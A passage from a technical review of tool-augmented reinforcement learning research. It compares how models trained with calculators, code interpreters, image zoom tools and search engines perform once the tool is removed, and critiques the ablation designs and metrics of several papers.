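The model that never saw the calculator demonstrations had the best tool-free score in the table, 0.553, which matched the constant-calculator model's score with its calculator. The demonstrations seem to have lowered tool-free accuracy by about 0.185, based on the difference between the two models that trained without a calculator, and the calculator then raised accuracy by about as much. The students attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites an older skill. They also note that the withdrawal model's reward was still rising when training stopped, so more steps might have closed part of the gap.

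An appendix to their report describes an earlier attempt. Before turning to the larger model for demonstrations, the students had used calculator solutions written by the small model itself, but could collect only 883. After fine-tuning on those, all three ways of training gave almost the same tool-free pass@1: 0.551 without a calculator, 0.579 with one always available and 0.560 with withdrawal. Tool-free performance didn't collapse, because the models had hardly used the calculator. Even when offered it, they called it at most 0.22 times per attempt on average, whereas the models fine-tuned on the larger set of demonstrations called it five or six times.

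Having a calculator available throughout training therefore did no visible harm to a model that rarely called it. This fits the toy model of two routes, in which the model loses practice at a skill only when it sends the step to the tool. It also means that the main collapse is specific to one training setup, in which a tiny model was heavily drilled in calling the calculator and then rewarded for 100 training steps with the calculator always available.

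### How to calculate and what to calculate

Flores, Xiao and Xu, other students on the same course, trained the same small model on Countdown with a calculator. In *Tool-Integrated RLOO and Pass@K*, they conclude that tool use "teaches the model how to calculate, but not reliably what to calculate". In one of their examples, the target is 62 and the numbers are 48, 28 and 42. The model sends 28 − (42 − 48) to the calculator, which returns 34, and then submits that expression as its answer. The call is valid and uses the right numbers, but the model needed to swap the signs of 28 and 42 to get a correct answer, 48 + 42 − 28.

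The demonstrations probably explain much of this behaviour. Flores and colleagues fine-tuned the model on solutions found by a program that tried expressions in order. Each demonstration went straight from the puzzle to one correct expression, the calculator's confirmation and the answer. None showed a search or another attempt after the calculator returned the wrong number. So the model learned to guess an expression, have it evaluated and submit it whatever the result. With the calculator available, pass@1 was 0.12 when the demonstrations included one solution per puzzle and 0.22 when they included up to four. The starting model had scored 0.285 in plain text.

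Pass@16 for the version with up to four solutions was 0.60. The model produced an average of 12.6 different expressions in 16 attempts, and on 19 of the 50 puzzles the first attempt failed but a later one succeeded. Flores and colleagues interpret this as difficulty putting the right expression first. Guessing could equally explain it, because a dozen different legal expressions will hit the target fairly often on a puzzle with three or four numbers.

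Their reinforcement learning results add little to the conclusion. The training ran for only 50 steps and mostly used extra rewards for legal numbers, valid calls and a calculator result equal to the target. When they removed these rewards, every call produced an error. Their best tool-trained model scored 0.06 on pass@1. The 50-step text-only baseline scored 0.04, far below the untrained starting model, which suggests that its training had gone wrong too. They trained each model once and never tested the tool-trained ones with the calculator off. The conclusion therefore applies to supervised fine-tuning on a narrow kind of demonstration, and gives little evidence about what a model retains from training with an outcome reward.

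Xu and Wang have better evidence for the same distinction, from the errors their model made before it had a calculator. On puzzles with three numbers, about 32 per cent of all its responses were wrong and contained a miscalculation, and about 10 per cent were wrong because the plan missed the target (some had both faults). With four numbers, both figures were about 40 per cent. A calculator can correct the miscalculations but not the faulty plans, which become more common as the puzzles get harder.

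In the main comparison, the model fine-tuned on calculator demonstrations had a pass@1 of 35.8 per cent on 1,024 new puzzles, against 26.4 per cent for the model without a calculator. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning with RLOO, the scores were 56.6 and 50.6 per cent. The calculator model's lead shrank from 9.4 points to 6.0, so most of the calculator's benefit was present before reinforcement learning started. The calculator model kept its calculator during testing, so its accuracy without one is unknown.

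Their model would probably lose less without its calculator than the one that fell to 0.036. Its demonstrations either inserted a calculator call where an earlier solution had gone wrong or added one at the end to confirm a correct answer. After reinforcement learning, the model made about one call per attempt. A model that works out the sums and then checks them is still practising arithmetic. One more test of the saved model, without the calculator, would show whether it does lose less.

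### Why many comparisons cannot answer the question

Papers on tool use often include an ablation, a test in which the researchers remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The usual ablation for tools compares a model trained and tested with them against a model trained and tested without them. Training and testing conditions change together, and the result mixes two quantities:

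lead over the control = tool gap + (tool-free accuracy of the tool-trained model − tool-free accuracy of the control)

The bracketed term is how much the model's own competence rose or fell because it trained with the tool. Readers can't work this out from a paper that reports only the lead.

*CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a Python interpreter with a version that relied only on its own reasoning. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, the tool-trained model scored 40.2 per cent and the control scored 15.4 per cent. That 24.8-point lead is compatible with tool training having made the model either better or worse than the control at working without the interpreter. If the tool-trained model would have scored 20 per cent without it, the tool gap is 20.2 points and training with the tool left the model 4.6 points better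 than the control. If it would have scored 5 per cent, the tool gap is 35.2 points and the model is 10.4 points worse than the control.

The control in this experiment also seems to have got worse during training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.2 per cent without tools, the control scored 1.1 after training, and the tool-trained model scored 13.0 with its interpreter. A 4-billion-parameter model went from 35.1 to 19.8 without the interpreter and 26.6 with it. Unless the original models were tested under a different set-up, neither kind of training improved programming, and the interpreter made up for only part of the loss. Xu and colleagues don't explain the fall. Their training begins with fine-tuning on recorded tool use, which may have caused the models to forget some of what they knew. A mismatch in the format of answers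 could also be the cause.

The same paper reports a test under the heading of internalization that is easy to misread. During training, when the model's code fails and the model then corrects it, the method of Xu and colleagues replaces the failed code with the corrected code, as if the model had got it right the first time. When they switched this replacement off during testing, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 72.7 to 72.1 per cent, but the Python interpreter stayed on throughout. The model had learned to work without having its errors replaced, which is useful, but the test did not measure how well it would do without Python.

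The design is common. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), which trains models to examine medical images, also disables tools for its control in both training and testing. Comparisons between different research groups' models are even harder to interpret, because the data and the algorithm differ too. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, report an average of 52.4 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks for their model with an interpreter, and 39.3 per cent for the best of several models that other groups trained to reason in text.

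### Larger models trained with a code interpreter

Few tool-free scores seem to be available for larger models trained with a code interpreter. Xu and colleagues' comparison table lists seven earlier tool-using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but gives only their scores with tools. Developers' reports on large commercial models may include more tool-free scores. None of the experiments described here used a solver, so for solvers there is only the theoretical prediction.

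Bai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a code interpreter on 38,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model wrote code in more than 85 per cent of its answers early in training and in nearly all of them by the end. They then tested the original and trained models on four sets of competition problems, both with code and with text reasoning alone. The trained model did much worse in text than with code. They conclude that running code had become fundamental to how the model works, and that the model struggles to adapt without it.

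This result extends part of the pattern from half a billion parameters to seven billion. The drop is a tool gap, and without a control trained in text, we can't tell how training with the interpreter affected the model's own ability. Bai and colleagues call the drop significant but don't quantify it in their discussion, and they don't report how many of the failed answers contained code that never ran. As in the Countdown experiment, we can't tell whether the model failed out of a habit of writing code or because it had lost ability.

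Their examples do show which steps the model left to Python. One problem asks for the largest real part of an expression in a complex number of fixed magnitude. The model reduces this to 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ without code, recalls that the maximum is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and uses Python to calculate the result, 540. Because the model used Python only for arithmetic, it should make more arithmetic errors than errors of method when tested without tools.

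The benefit of code also differed by subject: it was large in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very small in geometry, where success depends more on finding the right construction. If the drop in text-only scores comes from a lack of practice at computation, it should also be smallest in geometry, whereas if it comes from a habit of waiting for code to run, it should be about as large in geometry as in the other subjects. Bai and colleagues broke down the trained model's scores by subject only when it used code, so this comparison has not yet been made.

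In a few results, tool-free performance did not collapse. Hu and colleagues trained three image models with a Python interpreter and a zoom tool. The model that used tools most, on 75 per cent of test questions by the end of training, gained 8.0 points when tested without them, while the one that had almost stopped using tools gained 5.4. Heavy tool use did not prevent tool-free improvement in this case, but the questions were about images and charts, where the model has to do much of the task itself even with tools.

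Some methods aim to protect a model's skill without tools. Kumar and colleagues gave separate credit for each segment of an attempt, and their trained models scored about the same without tools as the starting checkpoints. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that its model beat the baseline by 4.8 points on AIME 2024 when neither could call a tool. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) explicitly aims to keep or improve a strong reasoning model's no-tool performance while teaching it to use tools.

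## Training with image tools and testing without them

Scores from tests without tools are easier to find for models trained with image tools than for models trained with calculators or code interpreters. Most of these scores are for models trained with crop-and-zoom, which enlarges part of an image. For example, to read the route number on a bus in the background of a street photograph, a model writes a tool call with the corners of a box around the bus. Software cuts that box out of the original file, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation as a new image. The model can then answer or ask for another crop.

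How much a model can learn from cropping depends on what it could already see without the crop. If the route number is still legible after software shrinks the photograph to fit the model's input, the case is computation-bound, and training can teach the model to find and read the number unaided. If shrinking the photograph makes the number illegible, the case is information-bound, and training cannot recover it.

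### Splitting progress into two parts

Ma and colleagues trained two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) had no specific training with the crop-and-zoom tool, while Qwen3-VL (8 billion) had learned to use it before its release. They trained both on about 15,000 questions, four fifths of them about high-resolution images, using GRPO and a reward based only on outcomes. Each model's image encoder stayed fixed. They tested 21 checkpoints on six benchmarks of fine visual detail, with and without the tool.

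| | Qwen2.5-VL, start → end | Qwen3-VL, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48% → 63% | 53% → 69% |
| Tool-available accuracy | 42% → 65% | 61% → 74% |
| Tool gap, in points | −6 → +2 | +8 → +5 |

At each checkpoint, let f be the change in tool-free accuracy since the start and d the change in the tool gap. Ma and colleagues draw both as curves over the course of training, measure the area between each curve and zero, and calculate

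tool share = area of |d| / (area of |f| + area of |d|)

The tool share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so the paper attributes over 70 per cent of the learning to the models' intrinsic ability. These estimates are rough, since resampling the test questions gave ranges of about 0.20 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.10 to 0.31 for Qwen3-VL.

The share uses absolute values, which discard the sign of each change, so it can reflect either a growing or a shrinking tool gap. Qwen3-VL's share of 0.22 reflects a shrinking gap, because its tool-free accuracy rose by 16 points and its tool-available accuracy by only 13. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share reflects an improvement with the tool, but most of that improvement only brought the gap from −6 back to zero.

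### Gains and harms

A tool gap near zero can mean that the tool makes no difference, or that it fixes about as many answers as it spoils. Ma and colleagues therefore compare each model's answers with and without the tool and divide the gap into four terms:

tool gap = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

Call gain is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it. Call harm is the share that it gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it. The schema is the tool's description in the prompt, which can distract a model even if it never uses the tool. The two schema terms cover questions where the model had the tool but didn't call it, and its answer still changed. Some of these answers will change just because the two prompts differ, so the schema terms don't measure distraction alone.

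The following table applies this to 100 questions, with invented figures.

| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 75 |
| Call gain | 8 (20 calls on the 40 failures) | 5 (12 calls on the 25 failures) |
| Schema gain | 3 | 1 |
| Call harm | 6 (20 calls on the 60 successes) | 1 (25 calls on the 75 successes) |
| Schema harm | 3 | 1 |
| Tool gap | 8 + 3 − 6 − 3 = +2 | 5 + 1 − 1 − 1 = +4 |
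| Right with the tool available | 62 | 79 |

The tool gap doubles here, although the tool corrects fewer answers than before training. Each term is the product of three factors, which explain why it changed. Before training, the model fails 40 per cent of questions alone, calls the tool on half of those, and succeeds in 40 per cent of those calls, so call gain is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.08. After training, about 42 per cent of such calls succeed. The model is hardly better at correcting its failures with the tool, but it fails fewer questions alone, and its tool calls turn far fewer correct answers into wrong ones.

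The real models behaved in much the same way. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer alone, it got the question wrong 40 per cent of the time before training and 4 per cent afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the figure fell from 16 to 7 per cent. When the models called the tool on questions they failed alone, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate went from 10 to 13 per cent and Qwen3-VL's from 41 to 37 per cent, both changes within the margins of error. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to coexist safely with the tool rather than to master it.

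The questions that the model still fails without tools late in training are harder than the ones it failed early on, which could hide an improvement in tool use. Ma and colleagues checked this by following the questions that the model had failed at the start. Tool calls on those questions became much more successful, but by then the model could answer many of them without a call. Tool calls hardly improved on the questions that the model still failed without them.

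Qwen2.5-VL still had much to learn. On three of the benchmarks, it failed 370 questions with the tool available that it had also failed without the tool at both the start and the end of training. It didn't call the tool on 271 of these questions. In a sample of 100 of those 271, the researchers judged that it should have called the tool in 82. It called the tool on the other 99 questions, but cropped the wrong region in 52 and gave a wrong answer from a good crop in 37.

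Other models have also started out worse with tools than without them. In *MEDVISTAGYM*, giving an untrained model medical image tools lowered its average score from 54.7 to 38.9 per cent. Training raised its score with tools to 63.1 per cent, but nearly two thirds of that rise only made up for the initial loss.

### The same ability without the tool

The 70 per cent figure shows where the improvement appeared but not what caused it. A model trained with a tool that always returned a blank picture would still learn from the rewards for its final answers, and nearly all of its progress would show up in tool-free accuracy. We would therefore expect a large tool-free share even if the tool taught the model nothing.

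Ma and colleagues trained control models without the tool. These models reached almost the same tool-free accuracy as the models trained with it, so the gain in tool-free accuracy is not evidence that the tool built the ability.

The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Another table in the same paper lists the tool-trained Qwen3-VL's final tool-free accuracy as 0.693 instead of 0.681, which would increase its lead over the control from 0.3 points to 1.5. There was also apparently only one run of each kind. But the comparison rules out a loss anywhere near as large as the one in the Countdown experiment, where the model that always had a calculator in training scored a tenth of what its control did when both were tested without one.

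The controls also cast doubt on how much of the reduction in harm came from practice with the tool. The Qwen3-VL control trained without the tool, but when Ma and colleagues gave it access during testing, its call gain and call harm both fell over training, much as they did in the tool-trained model. A model may become harder to mislead with a bad crop simply because it gets better at reading pictures. The Qwen2.5-VL control avoided harm by almost never calling the tool by the end of training. In a third arm, an extra reward of 0.1 for correct answers that included a call made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often, which raised both call gain and call harm.

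### Early tool use as scaffolding

*Diversity Over Frequency* presents the opposite view, that early practice with a tool can have a lasting benefit even after the model stops using it. The study started with Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL that other researchers had already trained to zoom, and trained it on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional relations in photographs, such as which way a person is facing. During training, the share of attempts that used zoom fell from about 20 per cent to 2 per cent, while accuracy on 5,250 test questions rose to 59.2 per cent. A comparison model that could not zoom during training or testing reached 58.1 per cent.

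The gap of 1.1 points could have several causes. The model that could zoom still did so in about 2 per cent of attempts, and if zooming turned half of those from wrong to right, it would account for nearly the whole gap. Another model graded the answers, and its grades differed from those of human graders on 4.4 per cent of the 384 answers checked. Both arms also started from Mini-o3, which had already been trained extensively to zoom, so the experiment tests the value of a little more tool use for a model that already had a lot of it.

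A second pair of runs in the paper gives more support to the scaffolding idea. These runs added a bonus for entropy, the variety in the model's choice of next token, whenever it fell below a target level. The bonus was meant to keep the model from settling too early on one way of solving the problems.

| Test accuracy | Zoom allowed | Zoom banned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.2% | 58.1% |
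| Training with the entropy bonus | 62.9% | 57.8% |

Being allowed to zoom raised accuracy by 1.1 points in ordinary training and by 5.1 points with the entropy bonus, even though the model again zoomed less as training went on, ending at about 3 per cent of attempts. In another run, the bonus applied only to the first 60 steps, and accuracy still reached 62.5 per cent. The variety of crops seems to have mattered more than the number of zooms. When the model was rewarded for zooming, it zoomed in every attempt, but accuracy rose only to 59.9 per cent and the crops overlapped as much as in ordinary training. With the entropy bonus the crops overlapped less, so the model looked at more of the picture.

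This would be good evidence for scaffolding if it held up over several runs. The paper gives only one figure for each arm, and for the runs with the bonus that figure is the best score at any point in training. The models trained with the zoom could also still use it during testing. A trial on medical images ranked ordinary training, the reward for tool use and the entropy bonus in the same order, but it had no arm in which tools were banned, so it couldn't test whether the tools caused the differences in score.

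### Questions that only the tool-trained model solves

Cui and colleagues examined how tools contributed on individual questions, to motivate a method that teaches a model to predict what its tools would return. They started with the questions that their model could at first answer only with a tool's output. Their "internalization rate" is the share of these questions that the tool-trained model later solved without a tool but the no-tool control still failed.

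They sorted these questions by shrinking each picture to the size the model receives, enlarging it again and running the tool on the result. If the tool's output still led to the correct answer, the shrinking had preserved the evidence and the question was computation-bound. Otherwise it was information-bound. The boundary between the two types was roughly where the decisive detail was the size of one patch, the small square that the model's encoder processes as a unit.

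The rate on the computation-bound questions peaked at about 19 per cent, then settled at 14. On the information-bound questions, it stayed at about 2 per cent, which Cui and colleagues treat as the noise floor.

Because the rate ignores the questions that only the control solved, it would be above zero even if the tool had taught the model nothing. Suppose that the tool-trained model solves a share a of the questions and the control a share b, with no connection between which ones they solve. The rate is then

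a × (1 − b)

If both models solve 17 per cent, the formula gives 14 per cent, the same as the final figure. Models trained on the same data tend to solve the same questions, so chance would usually produce less than the formula gives. Even so, the 2 per cent for information-bound questions is a poor guide to chance on the computation-bound ones. If each model can answer only 2 per cent of the information-bound questions, the rate there can't exceed 2 per cent, however much the two runs differ. Cui and colleagues trained the control four times, and comparing two of those runs on the computation-bound questions would give a more suitable noise floor.

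The fall from 19 to 14 per cent is also ambiguous. The tool-trained model may have lost some of what it had absorbed. But the control was still improving, and every question it learned to solve dropped out of the count. If that explains the fall, the tool only helped the tool-trained model learn some answers sooner.

The distinction between the two kinds of question is better supported. When Cui and colleagues raised the resolution of the information-bound pictures, the rate on those questions climbed nearly to the level of the computation-bound ones, so the obstacle was the missing detail rather than some other difficulty in the questions. The distinction also fits the results of Ma and colleagues, whose models gained 15 and 16 points without the tool while their image encoders stayed fixed. Most of that gain must have come from better use of detail that was already reaching the model, or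 from something unrelated to vision, such as answer format.

### Agreement on totals, dispute over causes

The experiments' results for total scores agree fairly well. In ordinary training, Ma and colleagues' tool-trained models and the one in *Diversity Over Frequency* all ended within about a point of their controls. Cui and colleagues' tool-trained model peaked at 0.76, against 0.72 for its control, but the 0.76 probably includes help from the tools. Subtracting the tool gap at that stage leaves a tool-free accuracy between about 0.70 and 0.72, no better than the control's best.

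The total scores and the internalization rate suggest different conclusions about what the tool contributed. Ma and colleagues' total scores suggest that it added almost nothing beyond what ordinary practice would have. The internalization rate is compatible with this if the control solves equally many questions that the tool-trained model fails. Tools might then change which skills a model acquires without raising its total score. Ma and colleagues could check this by comparing the two arms question by question in their own data.

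The runs with the entropy bonus are harder to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' control because the totals themselves differ by 5 points in those runs. A tool may help only when the model explores widely with it, which ordinary training discourages. The tasks also differ, since finding a small detail takes less reasoning than working out how objects relate to each other. The 5-point difference may also shrink if someone repeats the runs. For now, Ma and colleagues' control is the better guide to ordinary outcome-reward training because it covers two models and compares tool-free scores at 21 checkpoints.

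The enlarged images may also contribute little to what models learn. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) describes models that wrote out their tool calls as usual in training and testing but never received the resulting images. On average, they did about as well as models that received the images, which led by at most about a point on individual benchmarks. Writing down which region matters may itself help a model, much as writing out the steps of a calculation does. The comparison can't show whether writing the calls was necessary, because it didn't include models trained without them.

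Ma and colleagues found some signs of the same thing when two doctoral students and an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, reviewed the cases counted as call gains. The human and AI reviewers agreed that the crop had helped in 93 per cent of cases for Qwen3-VL, but in only 63 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), an audit of six models on five benchmarks, also found that models often call a tool without using the image it returns. A model that ignores the crop still trains on the original picture, which may be one reason image tools do so little damage to tool-free skill.

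### How earlier fine-tuning shapes tool use

The models in these experiments had different training before reinforcement learning, which affects whether they keep using a tool. Hu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 demonstrations each, of similar total length. A quarter of the demonstrations used no tool. The rest contained one tool call in the first set, two or three in the second, and four or more in the third. All three copies then went through the same reinforcement learning with a zoom tool and a code interpreter.

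| Calls per demonstration | Reasoning before each call | Questions with a tool call, before → after | Tool gap, before → after | Tool-free accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 623 tokens | 67.7% → 75.0% | −0.3 → 0.0 | 59.7% → 67.7% |
| Two or three | 302 tokens | 58.5% → 20.8% | −14.7 → −2.9 | 62.1% → 70.6% |
| Four or more | 161 tokens | 50.6% → 5.4% | −20.1 → −2.7 | 63.5% → 68.9% |

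The copies that had seen the most calls per demonstration ended up calling least. Hu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the success rate of those attempts and D the success rate of the rest. The average success rate is IC + (1 − I)D, so attempts with a tool beat the average by (1 − I)(C − D). If training makes each attempt more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, then

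rate of change of I = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows when attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one, and fades when they succeed less often. If half of attempts use the tool (I = 0.5), and the success rate is 0.4 with it (C) and 0.6 without it (D), tool use changes at a rate of −0.05. The toy model of two routes has the same push towards the tool, but it applies to single steps instead of whole attempts. This may also explain why tool use faded in *Diversity Over Frequency*, if zooming seldom helped with spatial questions.

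The simplified model cannot predict how much skill remains without the tool, because its equations imply that the success rate of tool-free attempts improves at the same pace however rare they are. In real training, a model that nearly always calls a tool gets few chances to practise without it, since each question gets only a few attempts (five in this experiment).

Hu and colleagues suspected that the demonstrations with many calls worked badly because they contained little reasoning before each call. From the third set, they kept the 320 demonstrations with the most reasoning per call and repeated them to keep the total amount of fine-tuning about the same. After reinforcement learning, accuracy with tools was 69.8 per cent, compared with 66.2 for the full set. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths reached 68.4, so the mix explains part of the improvement.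 In a related test, cutting about half of the reasoning before each call from otherwise unchanged demonstrations lowered accuracy from 67.9 to 65.9 per cent.

The extra reasoning in the better demonstrations taught the model to use its tools better, changing the tool gap from −2.7 points to +1.2. It did not measurably improve tool-free accuracy, which was 68.6 per cent, compared with 68.9 for the full set.

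## Training with a search engine and testing from memory

*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares several models on the question of who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. A model with a search engine has to split the question in two, find the founding year, 1812, and then recall or look up the president, James Madison. Practice on many such questions could teach a model facts, such as the founding year. It could also teach the model to break up a question and judge whether a passage answers it. Or it could mainly teach a habit of searching, even for the name of a president the model already knows.

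These need different tests. To test for retained facts, an experimenter would turn the search engine off and ask about things the model looked up during training. To test for the skill, the experimenter would ask questions that combine facts the model already knows, or put the relevant passages in the prompt. To measure the habit, the experimenter would only need to count searches on questions the model can answer alone. Most papers report only accuracy with the search engine on, which mixes all three.

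### The Search-R1 recipe

Many later experiments build on Search-R1, the method of Jin and colleagues. The model is instructed to reason first and can write a search query between two markers. Software then pauses the model, fetches the three most relevant passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts them into the text. The model reasons about the passages and either searches again or answers. If it writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the software inserts a short instruction to rethink. The attempt ends when the model answers or runs out of turns. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for good queries or correct format.

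The mask excludes retrieved passages from the update, so a passage that gives 1812 as the founding year does not train the model to produce that date. If the model repeats the date in its own reasoning, the update mostly strengthens copying from the passage. The same applies to the restated evidence in *R-Search*.

Jin and colleagues found that accuracy was 6 to 13 points lower on each of the seven benchmarks when they trained without the mask. The models could still search during testing, so this comparison is little evidence of how well they answer from memory.

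### Closed-book scores after search training

In a closed-book test, the model answers with no search engine and no documents. Jin and colleagues trained one model with a search engine and a control model on the same questions without one. The control scored 27.6 per cent. The search-trained model scored 43.1 per cent, but it was tested with its search engine on, so its score is not a closed-book result.

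Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come close to supplying the missing score in *AdaSearch*. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues had published and found that it searched on every question. To see how many of those searches were unnecessary, they had it answer again with a prompt that allowed only its own knowledge. Across the seven benchmarks, it averaged 27.6 per cent correct without search and 39.4 per cent with search in their re-run. A control model trained without search also scored 27.6 per cent.

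The model trained with search and the control trained without it have the same closed-book score to a tenth of a point. If the scores are right, training with search left the model as good at answering from memory as training without it. That would count against the prediction that the control should do better on facts it remembers only now and then. But such close agreement is odd for two separately trained models, and it would be automatic if the same closed-book answers were used for both rows of the table. Scores for each benchmark would show whether that happened. We also don't have the starting model's closed-book score under the same prompt, so we can't say how much either model improved.

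The evidence for a habit of searching is firmer. Over a quarter of the model's searches were for questions it could answer without searching. Lin and colleagues then trained models on each question twice, once with search and once from memory. These models were as accurate with search as models trained only to search, and as accurate from memory as models trained only to recall. Training on one skill apparently did not impair the other, at least in models with 3 billion parameters.

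Even a clear rise in closed-book accuracy would not show that a model had retained facts from its searches, because training without search can also raise it. When Lin and colleagues trained two small models with no search engine, average accuracy rose from 19.1 to 23.1 per cent for one and from 22.0 to 29.6 per cent for the other, compared with prompting the untrained models to reason step by step. Since no documents supplied new facts, the models probably became better at recalling what they had already learned, or at giving answers in the expected form. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) studies a simpler version of this training, in which the model must answer single-fact questions from memory without writing any reasoning first.

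*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) trains a model only on rare facts that it gets wrong, then tests it on different facts that it also fails to recall, even though they were common in its original training text. Since the two sets don't overlap, any gain on the second must come from better recall. An experimenter could adapt this design by training a model with search on one set and then testing it without search on both. A gain on both would suggest better recall, while a gain on the searched set alone would suggest that the model had retained those facts. None of the search experiments described here includes this test.

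### Taking the textbook away

The best evidence that practice with retrieval can leave a model with a skill of its own comes from mathematics. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove exercises from university textbooks. The model could search a book by keyword, view its table of contents and read whole sections, but the researchers had removed the exercises and their solutions. Another model graded the proofs, and a proof earned the reward only if eight separate reviews all accepted it.

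| Tool-free accuracy | Starting model | Trained with search or a book | No-tool control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions (Lin and colleagues) | not reported | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Mathematical proofs (Kong and colleagues) | 55.7% | 71.7% | 68.5% |

With the book available, accuracy on proofs rose from 51.5 to 79.5 per cent. Tool-free accuracy rose by 16 points, so the tool gap went from −4.2 to +7.8 points. The control gained almost 13 points without ever seeing a book, so most of the tool-free improvement came from practice at writing proofs. The remaining 3.2-point lead over the control is about 20 of the 626 test problems.

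The two arms also had different rewards. The model with the book received a bonus for correct attempts that consulted it, and a frozen copy of the starting model judged which lookups deserved less credit. The control got neither. Kong and colleagues trained another version with the book but with correctness as the only reward, which allows a closer comparison. By the end of training, it opened the book in 6.7 per cent of attempts and scored 74.9 per cent with the book available. Even if all of those attempts succeeded and would have failed without the book, the others would still account for 68.2 points, almost exactly the control's score. The book probably made the difference between success and failure less often than that, in which case this version was better than the control at working alone. This assumes that removing the book and its instructions would not change the model's other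 attempts, and it rests on one run of each kind.

The skill seems to be reasoning more than recall. About two thirds of the test problems came from books outside the training set, including all those in probability and statistics, a subject the model had not practised. But the tool-free scores don't separate these problems from the rest, and the model may have remembered some material from the training books. On CL-bench, where the prompt supplies unfamiliar rules or knowledge and the model has no tools, the book-trained model scored 17.1 per cent, against 16.2 for the control and 14.8 for the starting model. This is weak evidence that it also became better at using material in the prompt.

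The version trained only for correctness also shows that search training does not always create a habit of searching. It consulted the book in 36.9 per cent of attempts at the start of training and 6.7 per cent at the end, whereas Jin and colleagues' model came to search every time. The likely reason, based on the toy model of two routes, is that the book lowered the starting model's accuracy on proofs, so the reward at first favoured working alone. By contrast, a search usually helps a great deal on questions about Wikipedia articles.

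Training with an outcome reward can also leave a model's ability to judge evidence underdeveloped. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained with the Search-R1 recipe. It had to find a Catholic university, assumed that the University of Pennsylvania was one, and stopped searching. The paper's method has the model review its finished attempt during training, listing what it has established and what is still missing. The model is rewarded when its answer is correct after the review and heavily penalised when the review turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Without any review during testing, the trained model averaged 42.9 per cent on ten benchmarks, against 34.2 for a Search-R1 model trained on the same questions. Both models could search, so the gain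 is in judging evidence that a search engine has returned. Nobody has tested whether it carries over to reasoning from memory.

### Memorizing what the search returned

Song and colleagues try to make the facts themselves stay. During reinforcement learning, they take the model's correct attempts and extract the retrieved documents. A second model reads the question with these documents and writes out a solution that never calls the search engine. If its answer is right, they train the main model to produce that solution from the question alone:

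memorization loss = −(average of log π(next token of the solution | question, solution so far))

This formula differs from ordinary search training in leaving out the documents. To lower the loss on "Citibank was founded in 1812", the model has to predict the date without a passage to copy from. The masked reinforcement-learning update continues alongside this loss, and an additional reward favours correct attempts that use fewer searches.

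Song and colleagues tested the method by removing one part at a time. The table gives the share of answers that a grading model accepted and the average number of searches per question.

| Version | Bamboogle | Searches | MuSiQue | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2% | 1.74 | 32.8% | 2.06 |
| Without the memorization loss | 57.2% | 1.84 | 29.4% | 2.09 |
| Without the reward for fewer searches | 56.8% | 1.91 | 32.4% | 2.37 |
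| Without either | 54.4% | 1.92 | 31.2% | 2.40 |

They conclude that the loss turns retrieved content into the model's own knowledge. The figures give little support for this, because the search engine was on throughout and the number of searches hardly changed when they removed the loss. Some of the differences in scores may also be noise. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so a 2-point difference is only two or three answers, and on MuSiQue the version without the memorization loss did worse than the version without either part.

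The benchmark questions also differ from the 8,142 questions used in reinforcement learning, so a model could have memorized thousands of facts from its searches and rarely need one of them in the test. The obvious check is to turn search off and ask models trained with the full method, and models trained without the loss, about those facts in new words. Song and colleagues report neither that test nor a control trained by reinforcement learning without search.

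Liang, Ma and Chen (2026), in *Search-E1*, deliberately avoid this kind of memorization. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, they train their model to imitate a copy of itself that can see the queries from one of the model's own successful attempts. They hide the passages and the final answer from the copy, because seeing them would lead it to teach the model to answer without evidence. The model can then learn which searches to make and in what order, but not what they found. It averaged 48.2 per cent with search on the seven benchmarks, the highest in their comparison at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues want the model to skip a search next time, whereas Liang and colleagues want it to search well.

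SSRL (self-search reinforcement learning), which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the search engine from training. The model writes a query, then writes the passage that a search might have returned, and answers from that. Every fact has to come from the model's own memory, so the method can train it to recall facts and break questions into parts, but can't add new facts. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of search-augmented models, SSRL averaged somewhat lower than the matching Search-R1 model, but overall scores can't show which of the two recalls more from memory.

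### When searching displaces a remembered answer

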